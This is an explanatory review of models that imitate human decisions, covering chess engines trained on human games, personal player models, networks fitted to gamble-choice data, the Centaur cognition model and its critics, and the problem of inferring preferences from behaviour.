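Suppose three players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A model trained equally on all three gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At temperature τ = 1, it plays the best move as often as the players do. That rises to 57% at τ = 0.5 and 84% at τ = 0.25, and approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. The model outplays the players because the best move is the only one they have in common. Zhang, Zhu and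 colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although here the best move wins with only 40% of the votes.

They also prove that the model cannot beat the best player at τ = 1 if it matches the mixture exactly and every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Let R(f) be the average reward of policy f, such as the chance of winning. With k players f_1, …, f_k, the model learns their average f̄, so

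R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A second result is that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats every player if and only if always playing the most likely move would beat every player. This condition holds for a single player who usually finds the best move and otherwise picks at random. It also holds for several players who each play perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest, provided the test includes positions from at least two players' specialities.

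These proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. They also assume that every player could face every position, but most chess positions after about move 15 are new. In a new position, the model has no recorded choices to pool and has to generalise from what people do in similar ones. ChessFormer also writes moves one character at a time, so at low temperature it only approximates choosing the most likely move. If several knight moves are together more likely than one pawn move, it will start writing a knight move even if the pawn move is the most likely single choice.

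To find where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the version capped at 1000. Sampling at τ = 0.001 instead of τ = 1 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The gain was small on most moves but exceeded five points on a few, which fits the idea that low temperature mainly removes occasional serious mistakes.

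### Mistakes that people share

Now suppose the three players all make the same mistake. The model gives the best move a probability of 40% and the mistake 60%. At τ = 1, it errs as often as they do. Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 raises the error rate to 69%, and as τ approaches 0, the rate approaches 100%.

Players' mistakes can overlap somewhat before a wrong move becomes more popular than the best one. If a share w of each player's mistakes goes to the same wrong move, that move has a probability of 0.6w, which is below the best move's 40% as long as w is less than two thirds. At low temperature the model plays the most popular move, so it makes no mistakes in positions where that move is the best one and always makes a mistake where it is not. A model can therefore be stronger overall than every player it learned from, yet fall into a particular trap more often than any of them.

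Temperature determines how much human error an imitator reproduces. A practice opponent should sample at τ = 1 so that it blunders as often as people do. A program that suggests moves would do better at a low temperature, which filters out errors that people do not share, but it would still recommend common mistakes.

Maia's results suggested that many chess mistakes are shared among players. The move Maia predicts as most likely is sometimes the blunder the player made, so always playing that move would not remove shared mistakes. Removing them requires information that is not in the moves themselves, such as the values that Allie learns from game results and uses to guide its search.

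Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure at the 1500 cap to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. As evidence, they measured how much people's moves vary in positions that recur more than 100 times in a sample of games, and found that the variation fell as the cap rose. But the measure mostly covers openings and endgames, and it counts variation among good moves as well as among mistakes.

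The limits of the network could also explain the failure. Both successful versions ended up at about 1500 despite their different caps, which would happen if a network of this size, working without a board, could not play much better whatever its training data. Always playing the most likely move closed only part of the gap between Allie, a larger network, and the strongest players, which gives some support to the diversity explanation. But the same would happen if play at that level depended more on calculation.

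### Other ways to surpass the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of unshared errors denoising. They tested it with simulated experts writing about a network of invented facts. Each expert knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but at τ = 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Since the experts' errors were independent by design, the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often human errors are independent.

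A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know, an effect Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on a test split evenly between the two fields. If 90% of the text on each field comes from its specialist, a model that copies the mixture is correct 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even at τ = 1. The earlier proof does not apply here because it assumed that each source was equally likely to supply any answer.

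For two sources a and b, the model can beat both only if

E_x[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is the average reward of source a on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a. Sources that are better on a question must tend to answer it more often. This tendency can outweigh misconceptions shared by non-specialists, who write less of the text on the subject. Something similar may happen in chess openings, because players choose ones they know, but they cannot avoid difficult endgames in the same way.

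The model can also combine facts when no single source contains them all. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born. In the simulation, a larger model correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining facts in this way, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

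In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training alone, without a lower temperature, favours correct answers. He trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would divide probability equally between the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, the largest of four models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of that probability. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in solution length.

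In one exception, the correct solution slightly beat a false rule that changed only the first multiplication. In further tests on larger models, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn from the problem which wrong answer would appear. This is a single-author preprint on artificial problems, but it agrees with the chess example in its main result, which is that training partly filtered out random errors but mostly kept predictable ones.

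Krestnikov also shows that the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, can easily exaggerate a model's preference for the truth. If half the training answers are correct and the rest are split equally among N wrong forms, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With two or more wrong forms, the correct answer is more probable than any one of them, even though the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. On this pairwise test, the model that scored 59% preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. Low-temperature sampling works for the same reason, because the correct answer only has to be more probable than each wrong answer separately, not all of them together.

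### Matching the crowd and resembling no one

People also differ in which reasonable moves they prefer, and a mixture of players doesn't preserve the consistency of each person's choices. Suppose half of all players always attack, the other half always defend, and a game offers ten such choices. A model that gives each option 50% matches the crowd exactly in every position. But if it chooses afresh each time, it will make the same kind of choice all ten times in only 0.2% of games, while every real player does so in every game. Models that receive the earlier moves, such as Allie and Maia-3, can infer part of a player's style during a game, but their input at the start of each game doesn't identify the player.

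In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a separate model for each of 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games. They made each model by training Maia 1900 further on one player's blitz games. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best ordinary Maia model. The improvement persisted late in the game, where almost all positions were new, so the models had learned more than the players' favourite openings.

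The researchers also tested groups of players with fewer games.

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the ordinary one, probably because it overfitted the small sample. It needed about 5,000 games to do better, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

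The researchers could also identify players by checking whose personal model best predicted the moves. Given 100 games, they picked the right person out of 400 in 98.3% of cases. Using only blunders, they were right in 98.9% of cases. Some of these blunders may be bad opening moves that a player repeats, since the test included openings. Even so, blunders could not identify people if they were purely random or the same for everyone at a given level, so many must be personal habits.

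This changes the effect of a low temperature. In the first example, each of the three players had their own mistake, which they made 60% of the time. A model trained on all three and sampled at a temperature near 0 makes none of those mistakes. A separate model of each player, trained on that player's share of the same games and sampled in the same way, makes that player's mistake every time. A personal model therefore has to sample at τ = 1 to reproduce how often someone errs.

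### Personal models from twenty games

In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used a method called Maia4All to reduce the amount of data needed. It trains Maia-2 further on players with many games, giving each of these "prototype" players their own vector in place of the one for their rating category. A second network compares a new player's games with those of the prototypes. The new player's vector starts as a blend of the most similar prototypes' vectors, and only that vector changes as the model trains on the new player's games.

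With 20 games from each new player, Maia4All reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2 and 51.9% for training a new vector without the prototype stage. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20. The gain from 20 games was similar to the earlier method's gain from 5,000, but far smaller than its gain from 40,000. This comparison is rough because the players and starting models differed. The matching network could also pick a prototype player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games.

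*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 47,864 chess players, using one shared network and a style vector for each player.

Even the best personal models fail to predict about two moves in five. Some of these errors occur because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. Others may occur because the models lack information about the player's circumstances, such as how much time is left on the clock. Maia4All also leaves out positions where either player has less than 30 seconds left, so it does not learn how individuals differ in time trouble.

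Very strong players have been harder to tell apart with this method. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains for grandmasters. They suggest this is because grandmasters mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) gave Maia-2 a separate vector for each of 16 leading players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

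### What move-matching accuracy misses

Move-matching accuracy depends only on the move to which a model gives the highest probability. Suppose 55% of people attack in a position and 45% defend. A model that predicts those shares is right 55% of the time, and so is one that gives attacking a probability of 99%. A third model that gives attacking 49% and defending 51% is right only 45% of the time, although its probabilities are much closer to the real shares than the second model's.

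The imitation loss ranks the three models more sensibly, at 0.69, 2.08 and 0.70. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(− (1/n) Σ_i log p(a_i | x_i))

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely moves. The three models have perplexities of about 2, 8 and 2. In their work on Maia-2, Tang and colleagues warned that small gains in accuracy could hide larger gains in prediction quality. In their Maia4All tests, for example, the original Maia and Maia-2 differed by only 0.1 points in accuracy, but their perplexities were 5.45 and 4.53.

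Accuracy also doesn't depend on temperature. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the moves by probability, so a model has the same most likely move, and the same accuracy, whether it blunders like a person or never plays an unlikely move. Perplexity does change with temperature if researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model plays with. However, it scores each move separately, so it does not directly test whether a model's choices over a whole game resemble those of one person.

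Sogliuzzo and colleagues proposed comparing distributions of moves instead. They represented each move by the board before and after it, compressed this to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid. They compared how often the model's and the player's moves landed in each cell using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while games by different players differed by at least 0.101.

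On this measure, the personal vectors reduced the average difference between model and player from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a search reduced it to 0.101, even though accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy does not capture style, but acknowledge that the search and the compression may simply have smoothed the distributions.

The claim that the model plays in the player's style needs stronger evidence, because the model matches barely a quarter of his moves. The fall in accuracy is also much larger than any that Jacob and colleagues found when they added search to Maia. In addition, the positions come from the player's own games, so half of each description is already correct before the model chooses a move. A test with random legal moves would show how much this matters, but the paper does not include one.

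Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whole games. He built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without using any of their games against each other. He then had the models play each other and compared their games with 1,609 real ones between the same players. His measure was the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of simulated and real games with outcome x, which can be a result or a family of openings. If the models draw 60% of their games and win 20% each, while the real players draw 50% and win 25% each, the distance is 0.1.

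Hanna tried two methods. One replaced the rating vector with a personal vector, and the other adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves to fit the player's style. On games against other opponents, the methods reduced the average imitation loss by only 0.007 and 0.009, but each player's own model fitted his moves better than any of the other seven models did.

| Method | Distance in results, before and after | Distance in openings, before and after |
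|---|---|---|
| Personal vector | 0.164 → 0.150 | 0.554 → 0.537 |
| Adjusted move probabilities | 0.163 → 0.163 | 0.555 → 0.437 |

The second method greatly improved the match in openings but not in results, so a model can resemble someone in one respect and not another. For openings, matching each model to the right player also gave the smallest distance of all 40,320 possible assignments. But the real samples are small, with 25 to 131 games per pair. Hanna estimated that even a perfect model would show an openings distance of 0.381 before the adjustment and 0.319 after it. About half of the improvement may therefore come from the new distribution being easier to match with a small sample.

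We also can't learn much about the players' mistakes from these games, because Hanna used Stockfish to filter the moves. For each of the five most likely moves, he multiplied the model's probability by exp(−2c/100), where c is how many centipawns worse the move is than the best of the five. A move that is a pawn worse than the best becomes about seven times less likely relative to it. Unlike a low temperature, this filter also removes mistakes that everyone makes, as long as a better move is among the five.

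## Models trained on psychology experiments: choices13k and Centaur

In a psychology experiment, researchers choose which decisions people face, so they can give the same decision to many people and change one detail at a time. In chess, by contrast, most positions occur only once, and the players determine which ones they reach. However, people's goals in an experiment are less certain than in chess, so it can be hard to tell whether an unusual choice is a mistake.

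### A choice between two gambles

Psychologists and economists often study risk by asking people to choose between two gambles. In an example from TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), one option pays €100 for certain, and the other has a 75% chance of paying €150 and otherwise pays nothing. The second is worth €112.50 on average, but many people take the €100.

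Expected utility theory explains this by the value people place on money. If each extra euro matters less than the one before, so that the value of x euros is √x, the sure option is worth 10 and the gamble 0.75 × √150 ≈ 9.2. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also allows people to distort probabilities:

V = Σ_i π(p_i) · v(x_i)

Here x_i is a possible payoff, p_i its probability, v the value a person places on it, and π the weight they give its probability. If someone treats a 75% chance as if it were 60%, the gamble feels worth €90, even if they value every euro equally. Both theories predict the same choice, so it takes many different problems to tell them apart.

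TU Darmstadt's article calls such choices errors because they lose money on average, but a person who needs €100 for the rent has a good reason to make them. Choosing a dominated gamble is harder to defend. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. For example, a 60% chance of €10 dominates a 50% chance of €10. Anyone who picks the dominated gamble is probably confused, careless or guessing, so these choices are the closest equivalent to losing a queen by mistake in chess.

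### Why early networks lost to psychological theories

Until recently, the largest dataset of such choices had fewer than 300 problems. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued that standard machine-learning methods did worse than a psychological model called BEAST because they had too little data to train on. Human choices are noisy and differ between people, so a flexible network trained on a few hundred problems tends to learn the noise.

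BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) combines a person's estimate of each gamble's expected value with the results of four simplified mental simulations. It predicts gamble A if

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

Here BEV is the estimated expected value, ST is the value that the simulations suggest, and e is a random error. In the example, the expected values favour the risky option by €12.50. Someone who assumes the worst outcome compares €100 with nothing and takes the sure money. Someone who treats all outcomes as equally likely, or who cares only about whether they win something, also takes the sure money. The fourth simulation, which minimises the chance of regret, favours the risky option because that option turns out better three times out of four.

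To transfer this knowledge to a network, Bourgin and colleagues generated tens of thousands of new problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose, and trained the network on those predictions. They then trained it further on the few real choices. The resulting network greatly improved on the previous best results in two prediction competitions. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports a similar result from an open tournament, where the best predictions came from machine-learning systems that used certain behavioural theories as inputs.

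The other solution was to collect more data. The choices13k dataset has 13,006 problems. A computer generated them at random, so most are very different from the textbook examples. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), 14,711 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each answered 20 problems five times, making over a million choices in total.

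Participants had little money at stake. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reproduces instructions that set the bonus at 10% of the reward, or zero if the reward was negative, so a participant who lost a dollar on screen earned as much as one who won nothing.

The *choices13k* dataset gives the rate at which people chose each gamble in each problem. Like the frequency of a chess move, this rate reflects both disagreement between people and each person's inconsistency.

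### Networks with theories built in

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these problems to test theories of choice. Usually, a researcher proposes a particular formula for how people value money and checks how well it fits. Peterson and colleagues instead fixed only the general form of each theory and let a network learn the rest. For expected utility, the form was

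P(A) ∝ exp(η · Σ_i u(x_i) p_i)

A network learned the utility function u, which could take any smooth shape, but the model still had to multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. The model uses the noisy-rationality formula with η in place of β, so its score measures how well noisy rationality can do with the best possible utility function.

They then removed the restrictions one at a time. The next model also learned how people weight probabilities, as in prospect theory. Another could value a gamble in any way that did not depend on the alternative. The last was an ordinary network that received both gambles and could learn any relationship between them.

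| Model | What it learns | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two value functions and two weighting functions | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Preference accuracy is the share of problems in which the model favours the gamble that most people chose. Like move-matching accuracy, it doesn't measure how strong the preference is, so Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the squared error in the predicted choice rate.

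More flexible models needed more data. The learned form of expected utility needed a quarter of the roughly 9,000 training problems to outperform every utility function that researchers had proposed, and the learned form of prospect theory needed a fifth to beat the classic versions. BEAST was better than all the other models on small amounts of data, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew. Psychological theories may therefore have stayed simple partly because researchers had too little data to support complicated ones.

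The largest improvement came from allowing the value of one gamble to depend on the other. Further tests showed that the payoffs mattered most. How much people value €100 seems to depend on what else is on offer, which no fixed utility function can represent.

Peterson and colleagues condensed this into the mixture of theories:

V(A) = Σ_i [ω u₁(x_i) + (1 − ω) u₂(x_i)] · [ν π₁(p_i) + (1 − ν) π₂(p_i)]

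Two small networks set the weights ω and ν from the contents of both gambles. One of the learned value functions treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. One weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. The model therefore uses classic theories but learns which of them fits which kind of problem. If one gamble dominates the other, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of mistakes.

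These context effects do not seem to come only from pooling data from different people. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to each participant, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), extended the approach to two-player games. A network trained on over 90,000 decisions again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

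A short formula can do as well as the learned form of prospect theory. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a computer search for compact formulas that fit choices13k. The search rediscovered a version of prospect theory with a preference accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 82.33% for the form that Peterson and colleagues' network learned. The best-performing formula transforms payoffs and probabilities in a similar way, but bases the final choice on the advantage of each gamble.

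### Guessing among online workers

Researchers at TU Darmstadt then asked whether networks trained on choices13k had learned how people choose in general or how these workers chose. The networks most accurate on choices13k were poor at predicting the choices that 446 students at two Israeli universities had made in laboratory experiments.

Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A network trained first on BEAST and then on the students' choices was typically off by 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by 17 points on the online ones. If both groups had chosen in the same way, the two errors should have been much closer.

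When one gamble dominated the other, the students chose the better one at rates mostly between 84% and 100%, and the online workers at rates mostly between 62% and 97%. More generally, whenever one option was clearly better, the online workers' choices were closer to an even split than the students', possibly because some of the workers were not paying attention.

The Darmstadt researchers tested this idea by adding noise to the network trained on students:

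q = g/2 + (1 − g) · σ(f · log(p / (1 − p)))

Here p is the choice rate that the network predicts for students, q is the predicted rate for online workers, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A share g of the workers guess, and the factor f moves everyone else's choices closer to 50%. In the best fit, g was 27.6% and f was 0.62. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, the formula predicts that 76% of the workers will. If 60% of students would choose it, the prediction is 55%.

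With only these two numbers, the correction closed more than half of the gap between the network trained on student data and one trained on the online data. Noisy rationality alone cannot represent the guessing, because it makes costlier mistakes rarer, whereas people who guess are wrong half the time whatever is at stake.

The formula describes the difference between the groups but doesn't establish its cause. The students came from another country, worked in a laboratory, and had more money at stake. The rates would be the same whether a quarter of the workers guessed throughout or all of them guessed a quarter of the time. Still, the result means that the fixed rate of mistakes on dominated gambles in the mixture of theories partly reflects how attentive workers on one website were. Peterson and colleagues had confirmed their main findings with new participants and 1,000 new problems,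 but they recruited those participants online too, so the check could not reveal this kind of distribution shift.

A larger sample of the same workers would not help either. The correction works because it separates a model of preferences, learned under good conditions, from a model of the noise. A network trained directly on the online choices learns preferences and noise together, so it is suited to predicting those workers' choices but not careful decisions.

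### Centaur's training data

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model intended to predict how people learn, remember and explore, which a model of gambles cannot do. Its training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues rewrote the experiments as text, so each transcript contains the instructions, what one participant saw, and every choice that participant made.

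They began with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters that had already learned from a vast amount of text. They left these parameters unchanged and added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its layers:

Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

Here X is the input to a layer, W holds Llama's original parameters, L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, and α sets how much they contribute. The new matrices have 0.15% as many parameters as Llama. Training used the ordinary imitation loss, but only on the participants' responses, so the adapters did not learn to complete the instructions. When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes all the participant's earlier choices in that session.

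### New participants, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with established psychological models designed for particular kinds of experiment. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the average imitation loss, where lower is better. The column for guessing shows the loss from giving every option the same probability.

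| Test | Guessing | Psychological model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | Varies | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | Unclear | None | 1.92 | 1.65 |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that those models covered. But each psychological model used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could infer a person's habits from their earlier choices. Some of its advantage may therefore come from adapting to individuals, like the advantage of a personal chess model over a shared one.

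The new cover story changed a task that Centaur had been trained on from a search for treasure by spaceship into one about magic carpets. The test with three options added a third slot machine to an experiment on exploration, in which people choose between two machines whose payouts they have to discover. The psychological model kept the settings fitted to the two-machine version, which worked poorly with three.

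The evidence on logical reasoning is harder to interpret. The questions came from the admission test for American law schools, which normally offers five answers. Giving each of five answers equal probability has a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. The sessions may have included other responses with more possible answers, so Centaur did not necessarily do worse than chance. But its improvement over Llama doesn't show that it predicted people's reasoning well.

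All these tests supply the participant's real choices up to that point, so prediction errors cannot accumulate. Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur complete whole experiments using its own choices. In one slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and tried uncertain options about as often as they did. In another task, some simulated participants repeated choices that had recently been rewarded, others planned using the structure of the task, and others mixed the two, much as real participants do.

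### Predictions without the instructions

Critics have questioned whether Centaur predicts people's choices from the task or from patterns in their earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their responses. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model that has learned only this habit would have a loss of 0.50 in a task with two options. That is lower than the psychological models' average loss of 0.56, even though the model has no information about what the person was deciding.

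*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, attributes much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between choices. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur outperformed psychological models on some tasks even when its input contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the history of choices from its input.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, took this further by altering Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. The researchers removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

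Centaur still predicted better than the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when it was told to answer J. Given only the choices, it did better on two of the four. The Zhejiang researchers conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

The test that gives the model only the choices is the most damaging, because it leaves the model no way to work out the task. A model can therefore beat an established theory on these experiments without representing the problem participants faced. Habits like repeating choices probably also carry over to new cover stories and to tasks with an extra option, so they could explain part of Centaur's success there.

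The test that instructs Centaur to answer J is weaker evidence. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript shows the participant giving other answers, so a sensible observer would soon stop expecting J. Scoring only the first choice in each session would be fairer, because no earlier choices would contradict the instruction. Removing the instructions still leaves a description of each step, from which a person could often guess the task.

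Centaur was significantly more accurate with the original text than with any of the three alterations, so it does use information about the task. The simulations also support this, because a model that only repeated its choices would probably not earn as much as people do. It is still unclear how much of Centaur's overall advantage comes from using information about the task and how much from habits. A fairer comparison would give the psychological models a simple tendency to repeat choices and parameters fitted to each person.

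Habits are also part of human behaviour, so a model meant only to predict people should include them. The problem arises when researchers treat Centaur's prediction score as a measure of how well it captures reasoning.

### Whether predicting choices explains them

*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a broader objection. It first argues that Binz and colleagues did not test whether Centaur reproduces many of the specific effects that psychologists use to decide between theories. A model can predict millions of choices well on average and still miss an effect that appears in only a few of them.

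The second complaint is that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human thought, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers change an experiment or give it absurd instructions. For example, a human participant has to remember what happened fifty choices ago, but Centaur's input contains the whole session. If Centaur seems to forget as people do, it has learned to imitate the effects of forgetting, and it may not imitate them in an experiment that tests memory in an unfamiliar way.

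The final complaint is that even a perfect imitation would not explain anything. Binz and colleagues partly accept this. They call a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a theory of the mind, and say the next step is to translate Centaur into such a theory. They also give an example of how a predictive model can help.

In that example, people chose between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. This rule fitted their choices better than the theories in the original study but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In those, people had chosen the product with fewer positive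 ratings because a better expert liked it.

They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = σ · (x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Here x₁ is 1 if the best expert gave a positive rating and 0 otherwise, the other x terms do the same for the remaining experts in order of reliability, and σ is now the weight on expertise. Suppose only the best expert likes the first product and only the two least reliable experts like the second. Counting positive ratings favours the second product by two to one. With σ at 0.7, the first product scores 1 and the second about 0.86, so the first is slightly more likely to be chosen.

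This formula fitted as well as Centaur, and it describes how people choose in a form anyone can read. The formula provided the explanation, while Centaur showed that the earlier rule had missed something predictable. The method would be less useful where Centaur's advantage came from repetition, because the choices the rule missed would reveal habits instead of strategies.

Another dispute is whether similar behaviour indicates a similar process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another critique, says the claim that Centaur is a candidate for a unified theory of cognition assumes that it does. The same question arose with search in chess. Binz and colleagues offer some evidence from brain scans. Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people in a decision task better than Llama's did. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, the correlation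 improved by only 0.007. But a network's activity can predict brain activity just because both carry information about the same events, so this is weak evidence that they process it in the same way.

The Centaur researchers had not answered questions about the findings of a newer critical study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

### What text pre-training contributes

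Llama, which was trained only on general text, had a loss of 0.58 on new participants, almost as low as that of the specialised psychological models. It achieved about 70% of Centaur's improvement over guessing on the task with three options, and about a third on the magic-carpet task. Training on general text therefore gives a model a substantial ability to predict people's choices, even before it is trained on psychology experiments.

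This does not show that Llama had learned much about human error. Llama received each participant's earlier choices, and a language model can continue many kinds of sequence. Without any knowledge of psychology, it could predict that someone who had picked the same machine ten times would pick it again. Testing Llama on each participant's first choice would show more clearly what it predicts about people in general.

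Learning from text seems to help most when the experiment is unfamiliar. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller model, Minitaur, in the same way as Centaur but started from a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. It predicted people well in experiments close to its training data, but less reliably in new ones. Since both models learned from the same experiments, the difference must come from the larger model's greater capacity, what it had learned from text, or both. Training a network of Centaur's size on Psych-101 alone would help to separate these, although such a large network might overfit. Even Centaur began to overfit when Binz and colleagues trained it for longer.

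Language models do not reliably learn some human tendencies from text. When people still have several choices to make, they often try an option because they know little about it. Binz and colleagues note that many language models do not explore this way, although Centaur does after training on people's choices. People may rarely write down why they tried one slot machine rather than another, so text would contain few examples.

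*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to write out its reasoning about choices13k problems. Its explanations mentioned dozens of biases, including the gambler's fallacy, anchoring and the overweighting of large gains. They also mentioned a preference for immediate rewards and the influence of social norms, although the problems involved no delays or other people. The model had learned the names of many biases from text but did not reliably apply them to the situations where they occur.

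## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Models such as Maia and Centaur predict what people do. A prediction that a chess player will lose her queen is equally correct whether she loses it by mistake or sacrifices it, but an assistant meant to help her needs to know which she did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no record of behaviour can reveal what a person wants without an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not remove the need for such an assumption.

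### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In their setting, a person can meet various situations and has several possible actions in each. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy π names the action the person takes in each situation. (They leave out randomness to keep the notation simple.) A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

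p(R) = π

The planner contains everything about how the person pursues her goals, including her skill, haste and biases. A perfect planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while the planner of a hurried chess player returns a policy that sometimes loses her queen.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore predict all her actions, and only has to split π into p and R.

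Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π, meaning that some planner returns π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. It returns π even when given a reward function that rewards losing at chess, so the policy alone does not rule out any reward function.

In terms of probability, the chance of seeing the policy if the person's reward is R is

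P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

To calculate this, the observer has to decide beforehand how likely each planner is, and watching the person does not supply those probabilities.

The planner in the proof belongs to one of three extreme pairs that fit any behaviour at all.

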